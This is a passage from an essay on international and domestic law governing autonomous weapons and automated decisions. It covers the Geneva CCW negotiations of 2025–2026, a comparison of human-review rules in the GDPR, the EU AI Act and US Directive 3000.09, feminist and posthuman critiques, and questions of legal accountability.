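States have discussed a common rule for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on what a future instrument might contain and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

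The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, a human in the chain of command would assess what the law required, and those responsible would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. States should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change the limits of its own mission, including by learning as it operates, without human intervention. This provision addresses Matthias's worry about machines that rewrite their own rules.

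The draft also recommended training, understandable controls and measures against automation bias. It stated that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines" and left them with states, the parties to a conflict and individuals. It did not specify whether the programmer, the commander or the operator is responsible.

Some of the hardest arguments were about word order. In the final week, the chair replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Britain argued that human control was only one of several kinds of control a lawful weapon might need. Greece preferred the original but accepted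 the new wording because it still made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh feared that allowing people to exercise control "indirectly" could make their involvement merely remote or procedural.

Delegates also discussed a proposal to require that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout an operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, and that the requirement seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

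The ICRC's distinction is a better answer to Singapore's point than a demand for constant supervision. A commander can limit where and for how long an air defence system fires, even if nobody can judge each missile. But the commander must know enough about the area to choose the right limits, and conditions may change after the weapon is switched on.

The chair weakened the requirement that people understand the weapon. In a United Nations transcript from later that week, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text would instead require that the weapon's use and effects *can* be understood. The change is realistic, but it means that a clear manual might largely satisfy the requirement even if the officer has not read it.

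Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text also drops provisions on design and development and on ethical considerations, along with references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It says that Russia, the United States and other states weakened widely supported provisions. The loss of traceability matters especially for responsibility, because an attack is much harder to trace to someone who understood the weapon if nobody recorded how engineers built it and soldiers used it.

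The chair told a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the wording still required control and human judgement, along with measures on responsibility and accountability. Governments already disagreed about what they had accepted. Turkey said, in another United Nations transcript, that the wording set no new legal standard and should not require constant direct human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes.

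### The November compromise

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with this work. Peru's ambassador had proposed treaty talks, with a "draft protocol" by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

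Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. States will decide only after the drafting is finished whether the instrument is binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once.

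One diplomat at the talks said that military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol but that it "remains a possibility" (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). For now, responsibility for an attack by an autonomous weapon depends on existing laws of war and national rules such as the American directive.

### The five assumptions in the legal texts

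| Rule | Who must answer | What it tries to secure | What it mostly takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with official guidance | The organisation using the data | Authority, competence and a look at all relevant data | Time; that any competent reviewer will do |
| UK Act of 2025 | The organisation using the data | "Meaningful" involvement, or human intervention afterwards | What the reviewer knows, and how much time they have |
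| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Builder and user organisation | Understanding, freedom to override, training and authority | Time; independence, except in the two-person check |
| California's AB 316 | Developers, modifiers and users, if the claim succeeds | Nothing for a reviewer | No assumption about a reviewer |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Developers | Nothing for a reviewer in its liability rule | No assumption about a reviewer |
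| US Directive 3000.09 | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | Testing, training and understandable controls | Time; that trained operators are interchangeable |
| Geneva draft of December 2025 | States, parties to a conflict and individuals | Training, understandable controls, less automation bias | Time to judge each attack; that trained people are interchangeable |

The rules do most to ensure that reviewers have understanding and authority, which an organisation can document with a training certificate or a job description. None of these texts sets a minimum time for review. Time costs more to provide, because an office that gives caseworkers an hour for each flag needs ten times as many caseworkers as one that gives them six minutes.

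These rules also treat competence as a product of training. None of them would require the agency to look for caseworkers who know from experience that relatives lend each other money.

### Where feminist criticism has reached the law

Feminist organisations have worked on the Geneva talks for years. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), reports on the sessions. Before the experts met in March 2026, its *CCW Report* recorded that some participants already regretted the loss of earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The final text still left out most of that language.

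In WILPF's *Autonomous Weapons and Patriarchy* (2020), Ray Acheson, who leads the programme, cited reports that the US government had counted men of military age killed in drone strikes as militants. If engineers built a similar rule into a weapon's software, the weapon would select people to kill partly because they were male. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy, a research and campaign organisation in Berlin, has also called for a feminist approach to regulating these weapons.

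The December draft addressed part of this criticism with a request that states reduce "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". But a measure against unintended bias would not apply to a commander who deliberately treats all young men in an area as suspects, and cleaner data would not correct that decision. The deleted reference to ethical considerations might have given critics another way to raise the problem.

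Legal scholars have taken posthumanism further than the campaigners. Emily Jones, who objects to treating autonomous weapons as exceptional, edited *International Law and Posthuman Theory* (2024) with Matilda Arvidsson. The collection questions how international law puts the human at the centre and treats everything else as an object or resource. In a 2018 article on targeting and gender, Arvidsson asks what idea of the human the laws of war rely on when data and software help select the people soldiers attack.

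Little of this has entered the legal texts. The December draft states that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Jones and Arvidsson could accept that machines have no duties, but they challenge the neat division between a person who judges and a weapon that carries out the judgement, which the phrase "control and human judgement" preserves. The SCHUFA ruling fits their view better because the court treated a score and a banker's response as parts of one decision, though it did so without any posthuman theory.

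European law has done more than the weapons talks for the people affected by automated decisions. Under the AI Act, organisations must tell people when they use a high-risk system from the main list to make or assist a decision about them. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by many such decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. The Geneva draft gives no comparable right to people at risk from autonomous weapons. It is hard to see how an army could warn each person it means to attack, but it could explain to survivors and relatives afterwards what had happened.

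### From the operator to the public

If people control a system mainly when they buy it and set its limits, the public has a reason to want a say at that stage. In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a framework that would add oversight by institutions, including parliaments, to control by engineers and operators. This oversight would apply before, during and after a weapon's use. Green similarly proposed that elected bodies approve government algorithms.

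The closest requirement in the AI Act is Article 27. Before using many high-risk systems, public bodies must assess who might be harmed, how human oversight will work and what they will do if something goes wrong, then notify a regulator of the results. A benefits agency would have to consider families like this one in advance, but it would not need their consent or a vote.

Democratic control has limits in war because governments keep weapons secret and voters usually worry more about their own soldiers than about foreign civilians. A parliament might therefore approve a weapon that shifts the risk onto people who have no vote. Williams's proposal to consult those people addresses this problem.

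### The objection that law needs a name

A lawyer could object that none of these wider accounts helps in court, where a claimant has to name a defendant and a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person did and knew. Many supporters of strict limits on autonomous weapons share this concern. Panama told the Geneva talks that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

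The objection has less force for compensation, because the identifiable person can be a company or public agency. Both are persons in law, with addresses and bank accounts. Compensation also doesn't require a single culprit. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, if several organisations are responsible for damage from the same unlawful use of data, each is liable to the victim for all of it, and the one that pays can recover a share from the others. The family could claim the full amount from the agency and leave it to seek a share from the vendor. The vendor would be liable under this rule only if it had handled the family's data and was itself partly responsible for the damage, so a company that merely sold the model might escape liability.

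This arrangement fits Suchman's account of shared agency quite well. Investigators can describe the whole configuration without making the family wait for them to finish.

The objection is stronger in criminal law, where punishing someone for another person's choices would be unjust. International law does hold commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes if the commanders knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But an autonomous weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so this rule does not fit an attack that no person intended. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander was personally guilty, for example of launching a weapon the commander knew could not distinguish civilians from fighters.

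A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty. But another state would normally bring that claim, and the relatives of the dead often have no court where they can bring it themselves.
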